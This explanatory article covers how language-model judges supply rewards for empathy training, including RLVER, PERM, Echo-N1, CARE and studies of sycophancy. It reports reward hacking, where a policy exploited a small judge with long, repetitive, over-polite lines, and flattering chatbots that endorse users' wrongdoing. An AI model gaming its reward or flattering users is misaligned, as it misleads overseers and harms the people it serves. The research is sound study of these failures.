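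Dubois and colleagues also anticipated that a developer could cut short the answers on which a model did badly, so that the correction would attribute their low scores to length instead of poor quality. They slightly limited the estimated effect of length to discourage this. Without such a limit, corrected scores might also fail to penalize a chatbot that was curt with its most distressed users.

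Jisun's results may include a case of overcorrection. Removing a pattern associated with understanding from Gemma-2-9b's internal activity shortened its replies from about 100 words to 66, compared with removing random patterns. GPT-4o's score for cognitive empathy fell by 0.40 points. At 0.0067 points per word, the missing 34 words account for 0.23 points of that drop, leaving 0.17. When Jisun also compared replies to the same prompt, the remaining drop was 0.13, too small to distinguish from chance.

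The trained classifier, which reads only about the first 50 words of a reply, also measured a drop in understanding, of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 2, or 0.19 after the same adjustments. The replies may therefore have become shorter because they contained less understanding. If so, correcting GPT-4o's score for length hid part of the drop. The evidence is weak, because the classifier rarely detects intermediate levels of understanding and a second version of the analysis was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

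A more cautious correction would remove only the part of the length effect that human raters don't share. If a judge's scores rose by 0.010 points per word and human ratings of the same replies rose by 0.006, the correction would subtract 0.004 points per word. This would keep the credit people give for attention and effort, but also any preference they have for length itself. Removing that preference would require ratings from the people the replies were meant to comfort, and even they might mistake length for care.

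## How are judge scores turned into a reward for empathy?

Developers first used AI feedback to make models less harmful rather than warmer. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had a model answer harmful requests, criticise its answers against written principles and rewrite them. They then trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and the researchers trained a preference model on its choices to supply the reward. People still labelled which answers were more helpful. Models trained for too long answered many hostile prompts with stock lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

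*RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared training on AI labels with training on human labels. Human raters preferred the summaries of a model trained on AI labels to those of a model without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% with AI labels and 64% with human labels. In a further test, the researchers skipped the separate reward model and had a language model score each reply during training, as several later empathy systems do. People judged the results, but none of the tasks was about empathy.

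### What companies disclose about tone and character

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), OpenAI used a grader model to judge the tone of refusals by checking for specific features, such as a brief apology or judgmental language. When a request involved self-harm, the desired refusal also acknowledged the user's emotional state. OpenAI converted the grader's answers into a number and added it to the score from an ordinary reward model.

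Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) applied AI feedback to personality. Claude wrote messages that would bring out a trait such as curiosity, wrote several replies to each, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the trait. A preference model learned from those rankings. Researchers chose the traits and checked how each one changed Claude's behaviour, but the rankings required no human feedback. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude and said that Claude also uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies.

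OpenAI's Model Spec likewise describes how the company wants its models to behave. To understand how tone is rewarded in training, an outsider would also need to know which model graded it, how much the grade counted and how well it matched people's ratings. Four research systems from 2025 and 2026 provide much more of that detail for empathy.

### From a score to a change in the model

All four systems used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant in at least some of their training. The policy writes several replies to the same message, and a judge scores each one. The algorithm then calculates each reply's advantage:

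advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a judge scores four replies 2, 3, 3 and 4. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A judge that scored each reply one point higher would produce the same advantages.

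Score inflation is therefore harmless here if it raises every reply's score by the same amount. But the judge must be able to rank replies to the same message, which is harder than ranking chatbots by their average scores. If it gives every reply a 5, as Gemini did with o3-pro's Japanese dialogues, every advantage is zero and the policy gets no training signal.

### RLVER: a simulated user's mood

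*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used the mood of a simulated user as the reward. The simulated user comes from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project at the Chinese technology company Tencent. It is a language model playing a character with a personality, a detailed problem, a reason for talking and a hidden intention, such as wanting someone to listen without giving advice.

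After each reply, the language model answers a fixed list of questions about what the reply was trying to convey, whether it fits the character's hidden intention, and what the character would think and feel. It then changes the character's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points in either direction. The new score and the reasoning are then used in a second prompt to generate the character's next message. At 100 the character says thank you and goodbye, and at a very low score the character leaves. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so a conversation that ends at 72 gets a reward of 0.72.

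Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 such scenarios. Their best version planned each reply before writing it and was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Its average final emotion score on 100 test scenarios rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 79.9 of GPT-4o's March 2025 version. It reached 61.7 without the planning step, and the best GRPO version reached 72.0. On everyday chat, which it was not trained on, the best version improved from 37.8 to 62.1, well below GPT-4o's 80.9.

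The choice of simulated user made a large difference. Wang and colleagues also trained a model with a stricter simulated user, which revealed less and responded only when a reply addressed its actual goal. Even when tested on strict users, this model scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 for the model trained on easier users. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model early in training that rarely pleases its user gets too little feedback to improve.

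### What does "verifiable" mean here?

The V in RLVER stands for "verifiable", a term borrowed from mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code to see whether it works. Wang and colleagues call their emotion scores verifiable because each change follows from fixed reasoning steps that anyone can read afterwards. The steps are based on the character's profile and the conversation. They also describe the scores as deterministic.

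This has some merit, because the script specifies what the character secretly wants, so a reader can check whether a reply provided it, which a bare empathy score doesn't allow. But a language model, not the script, decides whether a sentence of comfort comforts the character at all and whether it is worth 3 points or 8. Even if the model always gave the same conversation the same score, the score could still be wrong. Replacing the model that plays the user also changes the emotion score considerably, whereas a correct proof stays correct no matter who checks it. *Echo-N1* and the paper on CARE, which present two of the other systems, describe empathetic conversation as non-verifiable.

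The evidence that simulated moods resemble human ones is also weaker than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues report that, across the models they tested, final emotion scores correlated at 0.82 with scores on a psychological questionnaire about the quality of a helping relationship. No person filled in the questionnaire. Because DeepSeek-V3 both played the character and rated how well the character's written thoughts matched the questionnaire's statements, the correlation mostly shows that the model is consistent with itself.

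In a smaller human check, four annotators read 100 moments from conversations, with the same information the simulator had, and decided whether the character's mood should rise or fall. They agreed with the simulator 85% of the time on average, and with each other 79% of the time. This suggests the simulator usually gets the direction of a change right. The annotators didn't judge the size of the change, which also determines the reward, and they were predicting a scripted character's reaction rather than reporting their own.

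The scripts influence what the policy learns. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the character feels blameless and wants the other person to agree, and in another 57 the character wants sincere praise. So in about a quarter of the scenarios, the reward favours agreement or praise that the character may not deserve.

### PERM: three scores and a harmonic mean

A user's reaction is only one side of an empathetic exchange. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, start from a theory that the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard proposed in 1981, in which a helper first understands someone, then expresses that understanding, and the other person finally receives it. Their policy writes a private analysis of the user's situation before it replies. GPT-4o mini then gives three scores from 1 to 5:

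- **understanding**, for how accurately the analysis captures what the user feels and why;
- **expression**, for how warmly and naturally the reply conveys this;
- **reception**, for how the user would probably feel on reading the reply.

After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, PERM combines them by their harmonic mean:

empathy reward = 3 / (1/understanding + 1/expression + 1/reception)

If a reply scores 4 for understanding, expression and reception, dividing each score by 5 gives 0.8, and the harmonic mean is also 0.8. A reply that scores 5 for understanding, 5 for expression and 2 for reception has the same ordinary average, but its harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 1 + 2.5), or 0.67. If its reception score fell to 1, the harmonic mean would drop to 0.43. A well-expressed reply therefore can't earn a high reward if it scores poorly for reception.

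The drawback is that errors in the lowest score affect the reward most. In the example with a 2 for reception, a small error in that score would change the reward about six times as much as the same error in either of the other two. Reception is also the hardest of the three to judge, and GPT-4o mini can only estimate it.

A fourth score, from a bystander's viewpoint, measures clarity, accuracy and freedom from flattery. It can only reduce the reward. A perfect score subtracts nothing, and a score of 0.8 subtracts 0.1. Wang and colleagues added it because a policy rewarded for empathy alone became ingratiating. A separate penalty applies to replies longer than 768 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

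Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,000 short dialogues cost less than $30 in judge fees. It raised the model's score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence that a language model scores out of 100, from 60.1 to 66.6. When the understanding score was removed from the reward, the model reached only 62.3, a larger drop than when either of the other two reward scores was removed. Qwen3-4B, which started out stronger, gained less, rising from 83.1 to 85.7.

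### Echo-N1: judges trained for the job

RLVER and PERM both used ordinary language models as judges. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that such judges were not good enough for a companion chatbot meant to sound human. When asked whether a person or a machine had written a line of conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 42% of the time, GPT-5 44% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 51%. Judges that the team trained for the task reached about 90%.

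The team also trained a judge of empathy. For each conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred what the user was like and wrote five possible replies, graded from poor to excellent. The annotator who had labelled the original conversation checked Gemini's work. Gemini then rewrote the weaker replies into an ideal answer, and the judge learned to prefer that answer to the weaker replies. If the annotators had also written the user's side of the conversations, as the description suggests, this system came closer than the other three to having recipients judge the empathy of replies.

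In training, the judge compares each reply with a reference answer that Gemini wrote and graded as middling. A reply earns 1 if the judge rates it better than the reference and 0 otherwise. The second judge adds 1 if it classifies the reply as human. The policy, based on Qwen3-32B, was trained first on example conversations and then on this reward with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

Two failures led to this design. One apparently occurred when the team trained the empathy judge with a reward that depended only on whether it picked the right reply. The reward soon levelled off near its maximum, but accuracy on held-out examples fell. Accuracy kept improving when the reward also included a score for the quality of the judge's reasoning.

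The other failure involved WorldPM, a reward model that gives each reply a single number without any reasoning. After extra training on the same preferences, WorldPM chose correctly on 98% of held-out pairs. The team's own judge scored 93% on a stricter test, which required the right answer with the replies shown in both orders. But WorldPM was much worse as a reward, and the policy's replies quickly grew to the maximum length. The preferred replies in its training data had usually been longer. High accuracy on existing replies doesn't guarantee a good reward, because training produces replies unlike any in the test.

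Zhang and colleagues tested the finished model in 30 simulated conversations. It met their standard for success in 14, while the original Qwen3-32B failed in all 30.

### CARE: rubrics that change during a conversation

In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) have a model write a new rubric at every turn, because the support a person needs can change during a conversation. Someone who has just been left by a partner may want comfort at first and practical help an hour later, but a fixed rubric rewards the same things at both points. Their method, CARE, divides empathy into cognitive, affective and proactive parts, where proactive empathy means strengthening the person's ability to move forward. The rubric gives each part a weight and lists specific criteria for it, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores the reply on each criterion.

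In one of their examples, a user is frustrated by a leaking pipe and a brother who won't help. The weights are 0.45 for proactive, 0.30 for cognitive and 0.25 for affective empathy. The reply's average scores are 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5 out of 5, so the total is

0.45 × 3.5 + 0.30 × 3.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 3.25

Swapping the proactive and affective weights would make the total 3.05. The change is modest, but it could reverse the ranking of two replies when one is practical and the other is warm.

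The rubric writer, based on Qwen3-8B, first learned to imitate 1,500 rubrics written by a larger model. It then trained on 2,800 pairs of replies. Three people chose the better reply in each pair, and the rubric writer earned a reward when its rubric favoured their choice. Before this second step, its rubrics gave cognitive empathy the highest average weight throughout a conversation. Afterwards, affective empathy had the highest weight until about the eighth turn, when cognitive empathy overtook it. CARE's training conversations lasted only eight turns, so the policy may have had little practice with turns where cognitive empathy was weighted most.

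On 166 new pairs, the finished rubrics favoured the reply that people preferred in 59% of cases, the other reply in 29%, and neither in 12%. This is clearly better than chance, but in that 29% the rubrics reward the policy for the reply that people liked less.

Huang and colleagues used CARE to replace the reward in RLVER and in MICA, another training method for emotional support. The policy was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO. On RLVER's test scenarios, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the version based on RLVER scored 91.4, compared with 79.0 for MICA, the best earlier method. Fixing only the criteria reduced the score to 41.6, and making only the weights equal reduced it to 64.2, so the specific criteria seem to matter more than the weights.

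### Who scored the results?

Language models supplied both the reward and the main test scores for all four systems.

| System | Source of the reward | Source of the main test scores | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVER | DeepSeek-V3 as simulated user | DeepSeek-V3 as simulated user | Direction of mood changes, in the earlier study of the simulator |
| PERM | GPT-4o mini | A language model, on EQ-Bench3 | Finished model's replies |
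| Echo-N1 | Trained judges, with reference answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro | Training data for the empathy judge |
| CARE | Trained rubric writer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 | Training pairs and finished model's replies |

The overlap is greatest for RLVER, which used DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated user both to reward the policy in training and to score it in testing. The test scenarios were new, but the simulated user's preferences were the same. For Echo-N1, Gemini graded the example replies, wrote the reference answers and judged the final conversations. Gemini also came first in the resulting ranking of models.

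Huang and colleagues reran the earlier systems with different judges, which gives some idea of how much the overlap matters. The table shows scores on RLVER's test scenarios.

| Judge | Untrained model | RLVER | PERM | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 9.6 | 91.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 9.3 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 27.3 | 96.5 |

RLVER's gain over the untrained model was 66 points in its own paper and 33 to 46 points here, which is still large, so the policy had learned more than how to score well with one judge. PERM, which trained on single replies, hardly improved on these long conversations and did worse than the untrained model under GPT-5.5. On EQ-Bench3, PERM gained 3 to 7 points, while RLVER gained less than 2 under two judges and nothing under GPT-5.5. RLVER and PERM each did better on the test that more closely resembled its training.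 CARE did well on both tests, but its developers ran this comparison, and its policy had trained on the same kind of simulated conversation used for the scores in the table.

People found smaller differences. In PERM's user study, 68 participants compared replies without knowing which model had written them. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as a 70% preference for PERM, but the win rates varied. For empathy, PERM's win rate against the untrained model was 62.5% on everyday dialogues and 68.8% on EQ-Bench3 scenarios. Against a model trained with a general-purpose reward, its win rate was exactly 50% on everyday dialogues, the kind of material PERM had trained on, and 66.7% on EQ-Bench3 scenarios. The margins of error were about 10 percentage points.

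To evaluate CARE, 15 annotators with a background in psychology chose the best of three anonymous replies. Leaving out ties, they chose CARE's reply 224 times, RLVER's 107 times and MICA's 104 times. This is good evidence that people prefer CARE's replies to those of the two earlier systems. The three language-model judges had scored MICA 18 to 32 points above RLVER on the simulated conversations, but the annotators chose the two about equally often. The annotators compared single replies, so MICA may have an advantage that appears only over a whole conversation. Or the judges may have given points for something that people don't notice or don't value.

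## What does a policy learn from a judge that shares its biases?

A policy learns whatever raises the judge's score, even when the judge is mistaken. Scoring every reply too high by the same amount does little harm. But if the judge overrates something the policy can easily produce more of, such as length or agreement, the policy can learn to write worse replies, and this has happened with a small judge. Using human raters instead of a judge would not have prevented some of the best-known cases of flattering chatbots, which involved people's approval.

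### Two replies and a biased judge

A judge's score for a reply can be written as

judge's score = human value + c + b × feature + noise

Human value is the average rating people would give the reply. The constant c is how much the judge inflates its rating of every reply, and b is how much the judge overrates some feature of the text compared with people.

In an invented example, people rate a 60-word reply A at 4.0 and a 160-word reply B at 3.6. The judge adds 0.5 points per 100 words to these ratings, so it prefers B, which scores 3.6 + 0.8 = 4.4, to A, which scores 4.0 + 0.3 = 4.3, even though people prefer A.

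If A and B were the whole group in GRPO training, human ratings would give A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1. The judge's scores would reverse these advantages, even though B leads by only 0.1 points, because dividing by the group's standard deviation turns any difference between two scores into +1 and −1. A bias just large enough to change the order therefore reverses the training signal. Inflating every score by the same amount has no such effect, because it leaves the advantages unchanged.

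B is 100 words longer than A and 0.4 points worse, so a judge prefers B only if it adds more than 0.4 points per 100 words. A second judge that added 0.2 would score A at 4.12 and B at 3.92, and its disagreement with the first judge, which adds 0.5, would reveal a problem. But a second judge that also added 0.5 would agree perfectly with the first, and both would wrongly choose B.

### How far can training push the error?

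Suppose people like replies of about 90 words best, and their ratings fall as replies get shorter or longer.

| Words | Human value | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (reply A) | 4.00 | 4.30 |
| 90 | 4.09 | 4.54 |
| 115 | 4.03 | 4.60 |
| 160 (reply B) | 3.60 | 4.40 |

As the policy's replies grow from 60 to 90 words, the judge's score and human value both rise, so training improves the policy. From 90 to 115 words, the judge's score continues to rise while human value falls. Beyond 115 words both fall, so training would settle at about that length and do little damage.

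The damage is small because this judge still penalises replies that are too long, and its bias offsets only part of that penalty. If it penalised excess length half as much as people do, the reward would peak at 140 words, where human value is 3.84. If it didn't penalise excess length at all, every extra word would raise the score and replies would grow to the length limit. The size of the bias therefore matters less than whether the judge still marks down a bad reply that has a lot of the feature it overrates.

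The result also depends on how strongly training optimizes for the judge's score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the usual objective as raising the reward while limiting how far the policy moves from a fixed starting model. A strong limit would keep the policy in this example near 60 words. In a simpler method, a model writes N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N selects more extreme replies, whose high scores are more likely to come from the judge's error.

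A policy also learns only from the replies it writes, so a judge that overrates 160-word replies has no such effect on a policy that never produces one. If the policy and the judge come from the same model or learned from similar text, the policy may already tend to write what the judge overrates, and it would then start learning from the error sooner. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, and testing it would require training the same policy on related and unrelated judges with equally large errors.

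### When the policy and the judge are the same model

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. They also used this model as the judge. The policy wrote 16 candidates for each line, and the judge scored each candidate from 0 to 1 on how similar it was in meaning to the line a person had written, and from 0 to 1 on how much of that line's information it contained. The highest possible reward was therefore 2.

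The reward rose steadily, to about 1.4 for a policy that answered directly and 1.8 for one that reasoned first. But two annotators, who didn't know which line came from a model, never preferred either policy's line to the human one.

| Training | Log-probability of the human line | Wins against the human line |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward, answering directly | −4.4 | 0% |
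| Judge's reward, reasoning first | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitating human lines | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reward for reasoning that makes the human line likelier | −1.24 | 49.75% |

A log-probability closer to zero means that the model assigns the human line a higher probability. Any reward that concentrates the policy on a few favoured replies would probably lower this measure somewhat. The annotators' choices are therefore better evidence, and they show that the judge's reward made the policy worse than before training.

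The policies' lines became long, repetitive and excessively polite. Some repeatedly confirmed details of the conversation or asked needless questions, some repeated recent lines word for word, and others offered several possible replies in parentheses. These parenthetical replies suggest that the judge, which was supposed to reward completeness, also rewarded length, because a line with several answers is more likely to contain the information in the human one.

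Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the policy learned new tricks. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. A stronger judge might therefore have prevented some of the damage, although the policy was never trained against Opus 4.5 and so could not learn to exploit its particular weaknesses.

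The team had checked its judges before training and dropped two criteria, intention and style, because even Claude's scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.34 and 0.35. On the two criteria it kept, Claude's correlation with people and Qwen's correlation with Claude were both above 0.5. These correlations guarantee little about how well Qwen agrees with people. If Qwen and people had nothing in common except what each shared with Claude, two correlations of 0.5 would imply only 0.25 between them.

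This is a clear case of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. It is less clear how far the result applies to empathy training, because the judge was much weaker than most judges of empathy and compared lines with a reference rather than rating their warmth. Still, Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in Echo-N1, where one reward model drove an empathetic chatbot's replies to the maximum length. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also describes work in which one model repeatedly judged another's output, and the scores could rise while true quality fell.

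### Do the gains survive a change of judge?

If a policy has learned one judge's errors, its improvement should shrink when a judge with different errors scores it. Huang and colleagues provide data for such a check by scoring several trained systems on EMPA, a test of whether empathy suits the particular user. The systems include RLVER, whose reward came from DeepSeek-V3, and CARE, whose reward came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

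| Judge | Untrained model | RLVER | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 26.1 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 14.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 19.2 | 38.4 |

RLVER improved only when another DeepSeek model was the judge. Its losses under the other two judges are small enough to be due to chance, but we would expect this pattern if RLVER had partly learned to produce what DeepSeek models rate highly.

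CARE's gain was 80 points with DeepSeek as the judge, 68 with Gemini and 15 with GPT-5.5. Judges favoring models from their own family can't explain most of that difference, because Gemini isn't related to DeepSeek and its scores still showed a very large gain. GPT-5.5 may simply be a stricter judge on this test, or DeepSeek and Gemini may share a preference that GPT-5.5 lacks. We would need human ratings of the same conversations to tell which judge was most accurate. Until then, the claim that CARE improves empathy is well supported, but we can't be confident about how large the improvement is.

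### Flattery that people like

So far, human ratings have been the standard, and any departure from them has counted as the judge's error. But people can also approve of replies that are bad for them. Allowing for this takes a second equation:

human value = benefit to the person + appeal that brings no benefit

A judge that matched human ratings perfectly would have no error in the first equation but would still pass on the whole error in the second. Suppose a man asks whether he was right to shout at his sister. One reply gently disagrees with him and has a benefit of 4.0, but he rates it 3.6 because it stings. Another reply tells him he was right and has a benefit of 3.0, but he rates it 4.2. Training on his ratings favours the second reply, and so does training on a judge that predicts his ratings exactly.

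Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, studied this kind of reply. Earlier research had mostly defined sycophancy as agreeing with a false statement, which leaves out advice, where there may be no fact to check. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's face, the self-image at the centre of politeness theory. It includes

- comforting the user without any criticism,
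- endorsing what the user did,
- hedging instead of giving direct guidance,
- suggesting only ways to cope when the situation calls for action,
- accepting a questionable assumption in the user's message.

In one example, a visitor to a park without bins left bags of rubbish on a tree branch and asked whether this was wrong. GPT-4o praised the visitor's intention to clean up. A human reader replied that people are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins.

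Eight models comforted the user in 76% of their replies to open-ended questions, compared with 22% of human replies. The models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for humans. The human replies came from strangers online, who may be harsher than a friend. When Reddit users had decided that someone was in the wrong, the models sided with that person in 42% of cases on average.

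Cheng and colleagues also examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets that developers can use for training. The preferred replies contained significantly more comfort and hedging than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept questionable assumptions or avoid suggesting action. About two-thirds of the requests came from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings, so this is mostly evidence about human approval. It suggests that people reward the wording of flattery more than its substance.

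### What flattery does to the person who receives it

Flattery also affects what people do afterwards. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

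Participants whose actions the chatbot endorsed rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than other participants did, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. In all three experiments, people rated the endorsing replies as higher in quality and were more willing to return to their source, so a developer that measured only satisfaction would have chosen the endorsing version.

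The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

In one of their experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the reply separately from its verdict. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The harm came from endorsing what the person had done. An empathy reward could therefore, in principle, favor warmth without favoring this kind of flattery, provided the judge can distinguish "that sounds painful" from "you did nothing wrong".

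### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

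An invented example shows how adding a signal can do this. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering one 0.5 points above the honest one. If feedback makes up 20% of the combined reward, the honest reply leads by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06. Raising feedback's share to 40%, with both signals unchanged, puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.08. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

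The checks before release also failed. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

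The episode is often cited as a warning about AI training in general, but it is weak evidence against language-model judges because the signal that OpenAI singled out came from people. The primary reward worked against that signal, and OpenAI doesn't disclose whether this reward came from a judge, a model trained on human preferences, or both.

### Does training for warmth reduce accuracy?

Training a model to be warm may also make it less accurate, even when the training uses no reward. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

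The warm models made more mistakes on questions with known answers, by an average of 7.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.9 for trivia to 8.6 for medical questions. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests.) When the user also stated a false belief, the gap between the warm and original models was 11 points. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and only 5.2 when the user showed admiration for the model.

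Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. Three models trained on cold, direct rewrites of the same replies performed about as well as the original models or better, so training alone didn't explain the gap. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

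The experiment does not establish why warmth and accuracy conflict. Models may learn the conflict from human writing, because people often soften the truth when they are being kind. Human raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness during the models' earlier training.

The result suggests that a reward for warmth alone could lower accuracy even if the judge rated warmth perfectly. This is an inference, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer has the same effect. The result also isn't an example of reward hacking, because no judge supplied a reward. PERM's bystander score, which takes points off for inaccuracy and flattery, is one attempt to prevent that loss of accuracy.

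Ordinary tests of ability may miss the problem. Apart from one drop in the smallest model, the warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Huang and colleagues report that CARE caused no systematic decline in coding, mathematics or following instructions, but that does not show whether CARE's policy would correct a sad user who is wrong about a medicine.

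### Is the reward really to blame?

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to training on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three small open models whose developers had released versions from every stage of training. The models first learn to continue text, then learn to imitate example replies, and then train on preferences.

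On the test of social sycophancy, the models scored 41–53% after the first stage, about 75–84% after imitation, and about 74–88% after preference training. Two other tests measured agreement with a user's opinions and giving up a correct answer under pressure. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most in a later stage that rewarded checkable answers.

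Yang and colleagues identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that was associated with sycophantic answers. In all three models, preferred replies activated this pattern more than rejected ones did. But each model was trained on 7 to 43 times as many imitation examples as preference examples, and the individual datasets that activated the pattern most were all imitation datasets.

These results weaken the claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in small models. Preference training could still contribute indirectly, because larger models that had been through it wrote much of the text that the small ones imitated. One model could learn raters' preference for flattery through its reward, and the next could learn it by imitating the first model's text. The experiment can't measure this indirect effect. If the effect matters, a developer could use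 a carefully designed judge and still start with a policy shaped by another company's reward.

### The case for judges

Judges may resist flattery better than many people do. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, Gemini agreed with communication experts much more closely than the more generous crowdworkers did. A judge also has no feelings to flatter when it rates someone else's conversation. A judge with an expert's rubric could well be a safer source of reward than a thumbs-up from the person who was just complimented.

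Judges can recognise flattery when asked to look for it. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o label replies for each of their five behaviours, and three annotators from the research team's circle labelled 750 of the same examples. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators' majority verdict at least 83% of the time on every behaviour, with kappas of 0.65 or more. Yet GPT-4o was also one of the most sycophantic models in the study, and hedged in 98% of its own advice. So a model can detect a fault that it constantly commits. A judge doesn't necessarily share the policy's bias when the two are the same model, and much depends on what the rubric tells the judge to look for.

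Expert rubrics differ on whether comfort is a fault. The guide in Kumar's prompt advises supporters to validate feelings before solving problems, while the measure of social sycophancy penalises replies that offer comfort without criticism. A judge that followed the first rubric perfectly would train a policy to score badly on the second. The experiments on tone and endorsement favour a compromise rubric that rewards acknowledging a feeling but penalises approving of an action without good reason. It is still uncertain whether judges can apply that distinction reliably during training, because the 750 examples were ordinary replies, not replies from a policy optimised to score well with the judge.

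### One tone for many users

Even a judge that is unbiased on average can reduce the variety of a policy's replies. Suppose 60% of users want comfort first and 40% want practical help, and their messages don't reveal which. They rate two replies as follows.

| | Users who want comfort (60%) | Users who want help (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting reply | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.72 |
| Practical reply | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.68 |

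A judge that predicts the average ratings exactly scores the comforting reply 0.04 points higher. Training then makes that reply more likely for everyone, although 40% of users would rate the practical reply 1.4 points higher. Limiting how far the policy can move would preserve some practical replies, but the reward would still favor the comforting reply for every user.

Averaged human ratings would have the same effect, but AI judges could spread it across companies. Companies that hire different raters will get somewhat different averages, while those that use the same few judges may all push their models towards the same reply. If those judges also underestimate differences between cultures, a way of replying that suits one country could become the default in many.

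The first part of this argument follows from the arithmetic, and the second is a prediction. Some evidence suggests that models already sound alike. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* found the same template for supportive replies in six models from three families and two generations. The template accounted for 81% to 92% of the tactics in replies that matched it. The researchers expect people to notice the pattern, and to find it clichéd, after several conversations. They examined finished models, so the common style could have come from shared judges, human raters with similar tastes, or models imitating one another's text.

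## Which safeguards correct which errors?

No remedy corrects every error a judge makes. Score inflation that is the same for every reply is easy to remove. Errors that several judges share, or that judges share with human raters, are the hardest to correct because the raters' agreement then hides the mistake.

### Asking about what a rater can see

A judge asked "How empathetic is this reply?" must first decide what empathy consists of. The rubric's writer can settle this by asking about behaviour in the text, such as whether the reply names a feeling the person expressed or gives advice nobody requested. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing such questions on experts and rewriting the ones on which they disagree. Agreement among experts also helps predict where a judge will do well. Across the 21 questions in their study, it correlated at 0.67 with agreement between experts and Gemini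 2.5 Pro.

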